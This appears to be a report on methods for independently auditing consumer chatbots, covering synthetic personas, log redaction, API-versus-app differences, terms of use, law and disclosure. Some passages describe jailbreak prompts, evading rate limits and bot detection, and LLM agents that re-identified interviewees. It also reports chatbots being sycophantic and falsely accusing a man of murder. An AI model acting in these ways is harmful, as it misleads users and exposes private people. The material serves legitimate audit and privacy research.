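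Harvey and colleagues found a good compromise for their audit of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. They started from questions Amazon had published, some of which shoppers had asked. "Is this coffee maker easy to clean and maintain?" comes from real use but reveals nothing about anyone. The team then used a rule-based tool to rewrite the questions in five English dialects, using grammatical features linguists had recorded, and added versions without capitals, without punctuation and with typing errors. They typed the resulting 720 prompts into Amazon's app from a new account and cleared the chat history after each one.

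When a question about a product left out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered wrongly 25 times out of 36 (69%), compared with 6 times out of 108 (6%) when the verb was included. Because software produced the African American English in the questions, Harvey and colleagues say that such a test shows bias against text in that dialect, not against Black Americans.

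Vignettes can describe more of a person's situation. Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025), in *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, invented ten adolescents aged 10 to 15. Some were curious about weight or dieting, others worried about their bodies, and two might have had an eating disorder. Two people with experience of eating disorders helped finalise the scripts, and the team checked with readability scores that the language was simple enough for the age group. They ran each script once on ChatGPT and once on Claude, from separate Gmail accounts, and analysed the 20 transcripts. The chatbots repeatedly encouraged the adolescents to talk to trusted adults, but did not direct them to regulated services such as the NHS, and some of their advice could encourage food restriction.

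No young person had to discuss an eating disorder for this research, but a clinician who needs a convincing detail for a persona may borrow it from a patient. The paper names both contributors with lived experience, so readers could easily have traced an episode from their lives if a persona had included one. A simple precaution is for someone other than the writer to ask where each unusual detail came from. Sheen and colleagues call their personas relatively simplistic, which limits the realism of the test but also makes it unlikely that a persona accidentally describes a real person.

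A language model can produce any number of personas, but they tend to resemble one another. In *Persona Generators*, Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026) report that simply asking for diverse personas usually produced stereotypes. They had a search program revise the persona-writing code over 500 rounds, keeping the versions whose personas differed most. On new topics, the resulting personas gave a wider range of questionnaire answers than those from rival methods, including a set of 100,000 personas based on US population statistics. This is only indirect evidence about chatbot tests, because the personas answered questionnaires rather than writing chat messages.

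No real person's record is used to create such a persona, but the model may reproduce a name or life story from its training text, and a detailed invention can match a living person by accident. That risk is greatest for rare combinations of traits, which are what testers want from this kind of generator.

### When "synthetic" prompts begin with real words

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* describes a simulator built from 298 dialogues in ProsocialDialog, a public dataset. GPT-4o turned each dialogue into a profile of the speaker's background, emotional vocabulary, habits, attitude to the assistant, sense of responsibility and goal. A model then played each persona twice against each of five chatbots, producing 2,980 conversations. In one run the persona followed a schedule, growing angrier until mid-conversation and then withdrawing, and in the other it had no schedule. At least one breakdown,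 such as a refusal repeated word for word, occurred in 77% of GPT-4o's conversations with the schedule and 64% without it. The researchers based the schedule on patterns in their own pilot simulations, so these figures show how chatbots cope with staged escalation rather than how often real users meet a breakdown.

Whether these personas are wholly synthetic depends on the dataset's source. For *ProsocialDialog*, Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3, an early language model, write the part of the person with troubling views, partly because such writing could harm human workers. Crowdworkers wrote the replies and revised the text. Most of the "users" were therefore artificial. But the opening lines came from three older collections, including a corpus of toxic and stereotyping posts, and some of those lines may preserve a real person's words.

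A team that wants to call its prompts synthetic should trace where their source material came from. Synthetic text can also be about real people, as it is in the interviews used in AgentDoxx, a study of re-identification.

Rewriting real chats keeps even more of the original. *PersonaFactory* (2026) uses a model to reword messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, in the style of different personas. In one test, about 99% of the rewrites preserved the user's intent. This is good for validity but poor for privacy, because the rewrites may also keep the illness, employer or quarrel that prompted the message.

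Redacting one conversation may not be enough either. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots to write stories, found that when a prompt revised an earlier one, the earlier version was in a different WildChat conversation 94.2% of the time. A team that removes a detail from one conversation may therefore leave it in another.

### Personas taken from real contributors

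*Wiki-Talkie* (Fucci, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) bases its personas on people who can be found online. It uses 91,021 discussions in five languages from the pages where Wikipedia editors argue about articles. A model wrote a profile from each editor's user page, which might mention gender, profession and interests. It also inferred habits, such as how the editor handles disagreement, from up to 50 discussions. The personas were meant to test how well models imitate editors as a group, but a team auditing a chatbot could easily borrow such personas.

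Wikipedia's licence permits reuse, and Fucci and colleagues did not ask the nearly 20,000 editors for consent. They accept that the licence does not settle the ethical question, since an editor who expects comments to be archived may not expect someone to build a persona from them. They therefore added several safeguards:

- **Rewritten profiles.** The model summarised each user page in neutral words and left out names, contact details and links. This can introduce errors, including false statements about sensitive matters, so the team checked a sample by hand.
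- **Coded usernames.** A hash function turns a username into a string of characters that nobody can directly reverse. Because the same name always gives the same string, however, an outsider could hash every known username and look for matches. To prevent this, the team added a secret value, called a salt, before hashing. Only the principal investigator can see it.
- **Access on request.** Users of the data must identify themselves and explain their purpose. The team asks them not to identify editors, but as a research norm rather than a binding condition.
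- **Removal.** Editors can ask the team to delete their data from later releases.

These measures protect editors' usernames better than their identities, because the dataset still contains their comments. Fucci and colleagues acknowledge that someone could trace these comments to the editors through a search. The licence also lets recipients pass on copies of the dataset, and later removing data from the original would not remove it from those copies.

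Models imitated an editor best after seeing 5 to 20 of that editor's real comments. Profiles with details such as gender and profession helped little and often made the text less like the editor's. A team can therefore leave out demographic details without losing much realism, but the largest gain in realism requires taking the risks of using real people's words. Even with those comments, the models wrote fewer negative remarks than the editors did.

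### Whether invented users behave like real ones

The main objection to synthetic prompts is that invented users write differently from real ones, so a chatbot may treat them differently. The gap can be small for a single message, as Chalkidis's rankings suggest, but it widens when a model has to keep up a conversation.

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared about 1,000 real conversations with simulated ones on the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation. General-purpose models playing users wrote between 309 and 2,102, disclosed more about their relationships and plans, and praised the chatbot more. A model trained on real chats wrote only 90 words. Real users can write even less when they want a quick answer. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), the median query to a Danish information service was 5.5 words long, and only 21% of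 queries were well-formed sentences.

Chatbots complete tasks more easily with talkative, agreeable users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed too little frustration, so the assistants succeeded more often with them than with humans.

The error can also make the chatbot look worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to handle shopping requests with an assistant based on GPT-4o. In the US results, simulated users made the assistant look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Changing only the model that played the user moved the success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulation also represented some groups less accurately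 than others. Averaged over difficulty levels, success rates with simulated and human users differed by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Because the errors vary so much, a team cannot fix them with a single correction.

A study also cannot rely on a model to confirm that its prompts sound human. In *PersonaFactory*, every model judge preferred the restyled messages to the real ones they were based on, even though the restyled ones overused greetings, slang and emoji.

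A model playing the widower in the study of 1,000 answers may well state his age, loss and sleeplessness in the first message, whereas a real widower might start by asking how to cook for one. A chatbot that responds well to the full account could still miss the hint in the cooking question. The team can reduce this problem by including short, vague and badly typed prompts, and by varying how much each persona discloses.

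Real chat logs also have gaps. Chalkidis found only four usable prompts about the conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel, because the logs were too old. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that many WildChat users talk only about coding. A stress test also needs plausible hard cases more than typical ones.

### Donated chats and user panels

Researchers can obtain real conversations with consent through chat donation, in which volunteers download their conversation history and share it. Donated chats preserve real wording and show how a problem emerges over several days. But donors write about other people, and a woman who agrees to share her chats cannot consent for the husband whose drinking she describes. People with the most embarrassing chats are probably the least likely to donate, so the sample may lack the cases that matter most to a safety test.

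In a user panel, researchers recruit people to write to the chatbot. Harvey and colleagues call prompts from real speakers of a dialect the "gold standard" but accept that outside auditors may be unable to afford them. Seshadri and colleagues needed about 40 people for most groups, and each spent 35 to 40 minutes on four tasks. Their design helps protect privacy because participants pursued invented goals in their own words.

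A team could do the same with night-shift nurses by giving them the persona's debts and asking how they would word the question. The nurses may still count as human subjects, but they wouldn't have to reveal their own finances. If the chatbot's scores on a small panel's prompts resemble its scores on the synthetic set, the team has more reason to trust the larger test.

### How real people get into the answers

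A chatbot's answer can contain a real person's data even when the prompt mentions no one. A language model can repeat passages from its training data, such as a clinic's staff page. Many chatbots also search the web, so a request for debt advice may return an adviser's name and phone number. A model can also invent a name that belongs to a living person, or make up a fact about one.

ChatGPT falsely stated that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had killed two of his sons. By his account, the story got the boys' age gap roughly right. In March 2025 the campaign group Noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. It argued that the answer broke the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate, and that a general warning about mistakes did not excuse this.

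The complaint is against the provider, but a research team that stored the false answer would also be holding personal data. The team can't just correct the text, because it needs a record of the error. It can replace the name, mark the statement as false and record the type of error, for example "false accusation of a violent crime against a private person". The GDPR also places special limits on data about criminal convictions and offences, so a team should take legal advice before keeping such an answer in identifiable form.

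### Screening, redacting and deleting the logs

A team can screen its answers in five steps:

1. Save the raw answers in an encrypted folder that only one or two people can open, and work from a copy.
2. Run software on the copy to find phone numbers, e-mail addresses, postcodes and likely names. The software should run on the team's own computer, since sending the answers to another company's model would disclose them again.
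3. Have a person check each match.
4. Replace private individuals with labels such as ADVISER-1 and remove their contact details.
5. Read a random sample of the answers in which the software found nothing.

The human check prevents the team from deleting evidence. Sheen and colleagues wanted to know whether chatbots directed adolescents to proper services. If a program had removed every phone number, an answer with a helpline would have looked the same as one with a stranger's mobile number. Helplines, charities and public bodies should therefore stay in the log.

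Reading a sample of the answers that software didn't flag can catch details it missed, such as "the head teacher who resigned after the fire", which identifies someone without a name. If a reader checks 100 randomly chosen unflagged answers and finds no personal details, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all unflagged answers contain any (3 divided by the number checked). With 900 unflagged answers, up to 27 could still identify someone. In the study of 1,000 answers, two annotators read every answer anyway, so they can flag identifiable people as they score. A team that uses a model for scoring has to plan time for the extra reading.

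An answer is rarely stored only in the log. Screenshots, backups, browser histories and the chat history in each test account may also contain it, so the deletion plan has to cover them all.

Deleting raw answers early protects the people in them, but a provider may dispute a quotation after publication, and other researchers may want to check the scores. The Barcelona team chose to store raw outputs for five years. A more cautious team could delete most raw answers once scoring is complete, keeping only the few that the paper quotes or that support a serious allegation. It could still keep the redacted transcripts and scores for the long term. Each file needs a deletion date and a named person responsible for deleting it.

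Prompts are easier to protect than stored answers. Most need no name, as in "I'm 58 and my wife died in March." If a test depends on a name, for instance to see whether the chatbot treats users differently by apparent ethnicity, a first name is usually enough. Full names are risky because a rare one may belong to exactly one person, and a chatbot with web search could match a common one to any of many real people. If a surname is essential, the team should search for it together with the persona's town and job, and discard it if a real person matches. For contact details, testers can use the web domain example.com, which nobody can register, and the American phone numbers from 555-0100 to 555-0199, which are set aside for fiction.

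### One prompt, written twice

A safe prompt for the night-shift nurse in debt might read, "im 34 and a nurse on nights. behind on rent and two credit cards. who can i talk to for free". The team invented the facts, the wording is short and imperfect, and thousands of people could have written it.

In the unsafe version, a team member finds a nurse's post in a debt forum and removes only her name. Capitals replace details that the prompt would give in full: "I work nights on the stroke ward at HOSPITAL in TOWN. My ex-husband NAME runs the garage on STREET and took out two loans in my name. What can I do about him?" The story is more vivid, but colleagues could recognise the nurse, and the prompt contains a fraud accusation against a named man.

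Suppose that the chatbot searches the web in both cases. The team might then keep these entries:

| Log entry | Safe prompt | Unsafe prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Written by the team | Adapted from a forum post |
| Prompt kept | Full text | "Nurse reports that a former partner took out loans in her name" |
| Answer received | A debt charity, its helpline, and one adviser's name and mobile number | The garage's address and a claim that its owner has a fraud conviction |
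| Answer kept | Charity and helpline in full; "ADVISER-1, mobile number removed" | "PERSON-1, business address removed; unverified criminal allegation removed" |
| Raw copy | Restricted folder; deleted when scoring ends | Locked at once; data protection officer decides on deletion |
| Use in the study | Scored as normal | Excluded; prompt rewritten and sent again |

The redacted entry for the safe prompt still shows whether the chatbot offered suitable help. Redacting the unsafe prompt can't undo the disclosure, because the provider received the accusation as soon as the team sent it.

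## Using a live service: accounts, terms of use and load

The API is easier to automate than the public interface, and providers sell it for that purpose. But auditors use the public interface because ordinary users get their answers there, and those answers can differ from the API's.

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues measured the difference by putting identical prompts to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by both routes. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six covered general knowledge and reasoning, in a version that cuts their 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three covered social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The team ran each question five times, always in a fresh chat. They sent it by both routes within seconds so that a model update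 could not explain the result.

On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the interface, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. Their interface answers also varied slightly more between runs.

Some individual gaps were far larger. In the sycophancy test, the chatbot was given a Reddit user's account of a quarrel and a rewritten version that reversed who was in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with the writer both times in 27% of pairs through the API and 56% through the interface, so a team that tested only the API would have measured about half the rate that occurred in the interface. On the social bias test, however, GPT 5.3 Instant did better through the interface than through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant on that test through the API but worse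 through the interface, so the choice of route can reverse a ranking.

Wang and colleagues also tried to make the API behave like the interface. They added system prompts circulated online as the providers' own, but the average absolute gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the API's randomness settings made no significant difference either, though they tried this on only two benchmarks.

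Providers do not generally disclose which model version answers in the app, so the team paired each product with the API model that had the closest name. Part of the gap between the app and API results may therefore come from different models rather than from the filters and instructions around them. The team could not switch off web search in Gemini and had to instruct the model not to use it. They also tested only one subscription level per provider, and used benchmark questions rather than natural conversation. These limits make the cause of the gap uncertain, but an API test remains weak evidence about what users see.

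### Accounts and pace

Wang and colleagues opened eleven new accounts for the study: five on ChatGPT Enterprise, three on Claude Pro and three on Google AI Pro. They turned off memory and chat history and started each trial in a clean browser, which stopped earlier chats from influencing later answers. New accounts also keep a researcher's private conversations out of the data.

To limit the load, they sent at most 150 queries in any three hours and paused for two hours whenever they hit a provider's rate limit (its cap on messages per user in a given period). Even so, their design implies about 51,000 prompts through the interfaces in eleven weeks. The study of 1,000 answers needs only 200 messages per chatbot, which would fit into two three-hour periods at the same pace. A team could type that many by hand, as Harvey and colleagues did with their 720 prompts to Rufus, a low-stakes target.

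Wang and colleagues state openly that they also used the cap to reduce the chance of triggering the providers' bot detection. Slow automated traffic puts less strain on a service, but it is also harder for the provider to notice. Pacing requests is considerate, but it does not replace the provider's permission.

A team that wants to describe what the public gets should include free accounts, even though they have tighter limits and may show advertising or use other models. A worried 15-year-old, for example, is unlikely to use ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations.

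### Who else receives a test prompt

On many chatbot websites, companies other than the provider also receive the conversation. *Penny for Your Prompts* examined 42 sites in May 2026: 25 general chatbots and 17 that offered help with education, health or law. The researchers registered two study accounts, one with a Gmail address and one with an address on their own mail server, and used no real users' data. On the general sites, they asked about the weather in a city and for a dentist in one of its neighbourhoods. On the specialist sites, they also sent invented sensitive questions, for example about anxiety medication or immigration status.

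The researchers recorded everything the browser sent out and searched it for their prompts and the titles the sites gave each chat. Twenty-one sites sent chat titles to outside tracking companies, and nine sent the user's exact words. Google and Meta received the most from the general chatbots.

The leak seems largely accidental. Website owners install tracking scripts that report the title of each page a visitor opens. On a shop's website, the title might be "Men's Running Shoes". A chatbot site often gives each conversation its own page, with a title that summarises the user's question, so the same script reports what the user asked about. You.com went further and put the prompt itself in the page's web address.

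Trackers could often identify the user. Of the 13 general sites that leaked conversations, 11 also sent the user's email address to a tracker, sometimes in scrambled form. On eight of those 11, the same company received both the conversation and the email address. The legal chatbot AI Lawyer sent the chat title and the email address to Meta and ByteDance in the same request.

The researchers tested from one location in the United States, accepted all cookies and ran one session per configuration. Their figures show that these leaks occurred, but not how often they would affect European users or people who refuse cookies. The situation also changes quickly. ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers during the study.

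This gives auditors another reason to keep real people out of prompts, since an advertising company, as well as the provider, may receive their stories. A dedicated email address keeps the tester's own advertising profile separate. Blocking the tracking scripts would prevent the leak, but the team should first check that the chatbot still works normally.

### What test traffic does to the service

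Load is rarely a serious problem for a large provider. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, who send billions of prompts a day, so a test of 200 prompts makes no measurable difference. But answers cost money to produce, and sending hundreds of thousands of long prompts through free accounts would cost the company a significant amount. Traffic too light to affect ChatGPT might also slow down a small charity's support chatbot.

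Invented messages distort usage data more when the counts are small. On Character.AI, users create chatbot characters, and the site displays how many messages each has exchanged. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found a median of 796 messages per character in a random sample. A tester who sent 200 messages to a character with that count would raise it by about a quarter and mislead the person who made the character.

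Test chats can also become training data. A model trained on an auditor's prompts may later answer them well without having improved in general, which would invalidate a repeat of the test. In late 2025, OpenAI could train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but by default did not train on API or Enterprise data. Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, and kept the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. Google warned that human reviewers read some Gemini chats and that it could keep those for up to three years. A team should switch training off in every test account. Because companies often revise these policies, it should also check them before it starts and save a copy of the version that applied on the day of testing.

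Invented emergencies can do the most harm because people may act on them. OpenAI announced in August 2025 that human reviewers check chats in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and can refer an imminent threat to the police. At that time it did not report self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A month later it introduced parental controls, under which staff may alert a parent if a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress.

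The team can reduce the risk of a false alarm when it writes the prompts. For example, the 15-year-old persona can describe skipping lunch without announcing a suicide attempt planned for that evening. No prompt should name a real school, street or possible victim. Someone should also check each test account's inbox daily, so that if a reviewer asks whether the user is safe, the team can explain at once that nobody is in danger.

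Some research questions, such as whether a chatbot will help plan a shooting, require a simulated emergency. The team could arrange the test with the provider's safety staff, who could then recognise the traffic but might treat it differently. Sending the prompts through the API may cause fewer false alarms, but it introduces the differences that Wang and colleagues found. A team that rejects both options should send as few of these prompts as the question allows.

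### Terms of use and account bans

Outside tests often conflict with the terms users accept when they open an account. *Experts call for legal 'safe harbor'* (Goldman, 2024) reported that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses. Three kinds of rule cause most of these conflicts.

In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms barred users from extracting answers automatically, and Anthropic's barred access by bots or scripts except through the API. Wang and colleagues warn that such rules may stop others from repeating their study. They released their software with advice to limit the rate of requests and comply with applicable terms. A small team can avoid the problem by typing its prompts by hand.

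Providers require accurate registration information and set minimum ages. A tester who registers as a 13-year-old breaks the accuracy rule, but may have no other way to see the protections the company gives teenagers. If the tester instead registers as an adult and mentions being 15 in the chat, the test shows how the chatbot treats a child on an adult's account, which is a realistic but different situation. A report should specify which of the two the team tested.

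Usage policies prohibit requests for help with violence, self-harm or fraud, but testers have to send such requests to find out whether the chatbot refuses them.

Providers have good reasons for these rules. Criminals, like researchers, automate requests, invent identities and look for wording that gets past safety filters, and a company that sees only the messages cannot reliably tell the two apart. Age limits exist to protect children. A general exception for anyone who claims to be doing research would be easy to abuse.

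The usual penalty is a ban, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) gives two examples. One research team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because repeated attempts to get past the safety rules led to account suspension. Midjourney banned Reid Southen from its image generator after he first reported that the tool reproduced copyrighted images. He opened two more accounts to finish the project, and the company banned those too without refunding his subscriptions.

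Bans can also distort what the public learns. According to evidence researchers gave to the Copyright Office, independent testers concentrate on Meta's open models partly because they can run these on their own computers without risking an account suspension. The most widely used commercial chatbots may therefore receive less scrutiny than their importance warrants.

### Computer-misuse and copyright law

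Breaking a website's terms is normally a matter of contract. In the United States it could become a crime if it counted as access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Christian Sandvig, whose work on audit methods appears earlier in this report, and other researchers took this question to court because they planned to test hiring websites with fake accounts. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that merely breaking such sites' terms would not violate the Act.

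The US Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer system off limits. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. It also said that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites against their terms is not in itself enough for a federal charge.

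A chatbot auditor who opens an ordinary account and types invented prompts is therefore unlikely to face federal prosecution. The auditor's legal position is weaker once the company has explicitly refused access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a letter telling it to stop. A tester who returns under a new name after a personal ban takes a similar risk. The Justice Department's policy does not prevent companies from suing or states from applying their own laws.

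It is unclear how much chatbot research counts as security research. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* relied partly on the Justice Department's policy in copying the descriptions of 5.76 million characters from Character.AI, whose terms it considered vague and restrictive. The study took only pages that anyone could open without an account, avoided disrupting the site, and argued that the work served the public good. These precautions are sensible, but a study of why people role-play romances is hard to describe as a search for security flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* notes that existing protections may not cover tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or toxic content.

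Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the head of the Copyright Office. Researchers and their supporters wanted a clearer rule, so they asked for an exemption for good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI systems.

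The Copyright Office agreed that the research was valuable but recommended refusing the request, mainly because the law probably did not apply. It considered three things that testers do:

- **Opening a new account after a ban.** The tester logs in with valid details, which is not the same as breaking the login system. The Office added that it was not approving the practice.
- **Getting round rate limits.** A program that slows down after an error message is complying with the limit. On the thin evidence before it, the Office did not think that switching between internet addresses was circumvention either.
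- **Writing "jailbreak" prompts.** These are worded to obtain answers that the chatbot should refuse. The system processes them like any other prompt, and its safety filters do not control access to a copyrighted work.

The Office thinks the real obstacle is that companies own the systems and decide who may use them. An exemption would not make a company restore a suspended account. The Office also had "significant reservations" about authorising people to use servers they had no legal right to access. It mentioned the cost of producing large numbers of answers and the possible effect on free services.

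The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, sided with the researchers. It argued that using a jailbreak prompt to extract a hidden system prompt could fall under section 1201, and it accepted academics' accounts that the law had deterred them. The Copyright Office replied that nobody had identified a specific project that researchers had abandoned because of the law.

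The Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted the Office's advice in full in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an Office official, Suzy Wilson, as saying that the decision was not a statement about the policy behind the research. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the reasoning, because a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite it, but regretted that there was still no formal protection. The petition period for the next round closed in August 2026, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*.

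### Safe harbours and access on the provider's terms

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour). Researchers need both because a tester who is safe from a lawsuit can still lose access halfway through a study.

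In return, researchers would agree to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The company would have to keep its promises even when the findings exposed it to criticism. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. The Federation of American Scientists published a proposal for Congress to enable such research.

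Some companies run programmes that give selected researchers access. Longpre and colleagues consider these programmes inadequate because they are poorly funded, admit a narrow range of people and depend on the companies under study. In a talk on the proposal, Longpre added that researchers without connections to leading laboratories fear losing their accounts, and perhaps a future job at the company. But selection lets a provider check who is asking for dangerous material, which it cannot do with an anonymous account. Vetted access is therefore reasonable for tests that need such material, but much harder to justify for 40 prompts about debt, grief and skipped meals, which any member of the public could send.

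A company can also give permission in advance. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* reports that HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security testers, has published a framework meant to give AI testers clear authorisation and legal protection. A tester should check whether the provider has adopted the framework, and whether it covers harmful or biased answers as well as security holes.

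European law offers chatbot auditors only partial help. The Digital Services Act gives qualifying researchers access to publicly accessible data on very large platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated. This access is better suited to studying public posts than chatbots, which write a new answer privately for each user. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, companies with the most capable models commit to giving some independent evaluators free access, but this does not give every university or newspaper a right to it. According to the preamble to the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, breaking terms of service should not be the sole basis for prosecution. However, national laws differ, and a provider can still close the account.

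### When to tell the provider

Reporting a fault gives the provider a chance to fix it before more people encounter it. How soon to report it, and how long to wait before publishing, depends on what the team has found.

| Finding | When to tell the provider | When to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A security hole or data leak that others could exploit | At once | After a fixed period for repairs |
| A private person's address, or a serious false accusation | As soon as the team has saved the evidence | Without the identifying details, whether or not the provider has acted |
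| A dangerous answer that the chatbot gives repeatedly | As soon as the team has collected its answers | After days or a few weeks |
| Overall scores | Shortly before publication, so that the provider can correct factual errors | On the planned date |

Security researchers have settled customs for when to publish a security flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days, and Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days to release a fix. They wait because the details of an unfixed flaw help attackers. That reason is much weaker for a finding that a chatbot often overlooks signs of an eating disorder. Nobody can use the score to attack anyone, while users and their parents could act on it immediately. The team can publish the result and withhold the most dangerous wording.

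A team that finds a fault may struggle to find the right person to tell. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that companies' reporting schemes generally exclude non-security problems. The team may have to write to the press office, the safety staff and, if the chatbot's answer concerns a real person, the data protection officer. It should send personal details only to those who need them to find the fault.

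Giving notice can also weaken an independent test. A provider that learns of the study early could block the accounts, ask for repeated delays or fix only its responses to the prompts it has seen. Midjourney, for example, banned Southen after he reported his first results. The team should therefore finish collecting responses before contacting the provider, set the publication date itself, and let the provider comment on the findings but not edit them.

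The team can also hold back some prompts from the provider. Suppose it shows the provider 30 of its 40 prompts, then runs all 40 again after the provider announces a repair. If the chatbot improves on the 30 but not on the other 10, the provider has probably corrected the examples rather than the underlying fault.

*Penny for Your Prompts* reports notifying all 19 sites that were still leaking conversations and receiving responses from seven. Four forwarded the message to the appropriate staff, two acknowledged it, and one, TheLawGPT, changed its tracker settings to stop the leak. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* reports that a character described as a "pedophile" was still online several months after the researchers told Character.AI about it.

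## How people are re-identified from published text and what reduces the risk

Some chatbot audits depend on text from real people, such as conversations donated by volunteers, interviews about how people use a chatbot, or forum posts about one. Teams usually remove names before they publish this text or share it with other researchers. A stranger may still be able to link the text to the person it concerns, which is called re-identification, by searching for the facts in it or for its exact words.

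### How ordinary details single someone out

A full name or a phone number identifies a person directly. A quasi-identifier is a detail that does not identify a person on its own but helps to do so when combined with other details. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (Lison and Anderson, 2025) gives year of birth, occupation, gender, home town and nationality as examples.

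Suppose a man donates a chat about his debts. His name is gone, but the chat shows that he lives in a city of 500,000 people, works as a nurse, is 34 and has twins. The table uses invented round numbers to estimate how many residents fit that description.

| Detail | Assumed share | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the city | | 500,000 |
| Is a nurse | 1 in 100 | 5,000 |
| Is a man | 1 in 10 | 500 |
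| Is 34 | 1 in 40 | 12 or 13 |
| Has twins | 1 in 50 | 0.25 |

The last figure is an average, so most cities of this size would have no such man. Given that this city has one, the chance that nobody else fits is about 78%. The calculation assumes that the details are independent, which is rarely exactly true, but the count falls quickly even if some of the shares are wrong. A colleague who already knows about the twins would need fewer details.

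Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that ZIP code, gender and date of birth together could single out about 87% of the US population. Free text can be just as revealing. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search records with numbers in place of usernames, and *New York Times* reporters soon traced one set of searches to the woman who had typed them.

### Why k-anonymity suits tables better than chats

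The best-known protection against this kind of matching is k-anonymity. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it belongs to at least k records. With k = 5, someone who knows the nurse's age, job and city can narrow the search to no fewer than five rows. To achieve this, a team makes values less precise, for example by replacing 34 with "30–39", and deletes rows that are still unusual. But if all five rows record unpaid debts, an outsider still learns that the nurse has debts without knowing which row is his.

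The method also requires the team to know in advance which columns an outsider could use to identify someone. A chat has no columns, and almost anything in it could be a quasi-identifier, including the twins, a strike at the hospital or an unusual hobby. If a team kept only facts found in at least five chats, it would delete most of what makes the chats worth studying.

Lison and Anderson apply the same idea to wording. Their program counts how many documents in a collection contain each phrase, then uses a language model to rewrite every phrase that occurs in fewer than k of them. In 13,759 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, about 93% of eight-word phrases occurred in only one document, so anyone who can search the collection can trace almost any longer quotation to its source. Asking a model to rewrite the text removed only 40–50% of these direct links. Giving it a list of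 the rare phrases worked much better, but Lison and Anderson acknowledge that a search by meaning could still find the original.

### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

Anthropic (2025) used an AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, to ask 1,250 professionals how they work with AI. They included 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 creative professionals. In December 2025, Anthropic put their transcripts online with some details redacted.

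Within a day, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University warned the company that strangers could identify some of the scientists. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) outlines the method. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent project from the first idea to the final output. A language model picked out the 24 interviews in which scientists discussed published work. Another model searched the web for matching publications, and Li checked the highest-confidence matches by hand.

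Six of the 24 interviews matched specific publications. Some were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have a single author. A paper with several authors only narrows the candidates to those authors. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own search agent on 33 of the scientists. It gave a name in 11 cases, and the team judged nine of the names correct and two wrong. In the other 22 cases it refused or gave no name. Both studies relied on human judgement rather than an answer key, so their exact success rates are uncertain. Six of the 125 scientists is about 5%, and nine is about 7%.

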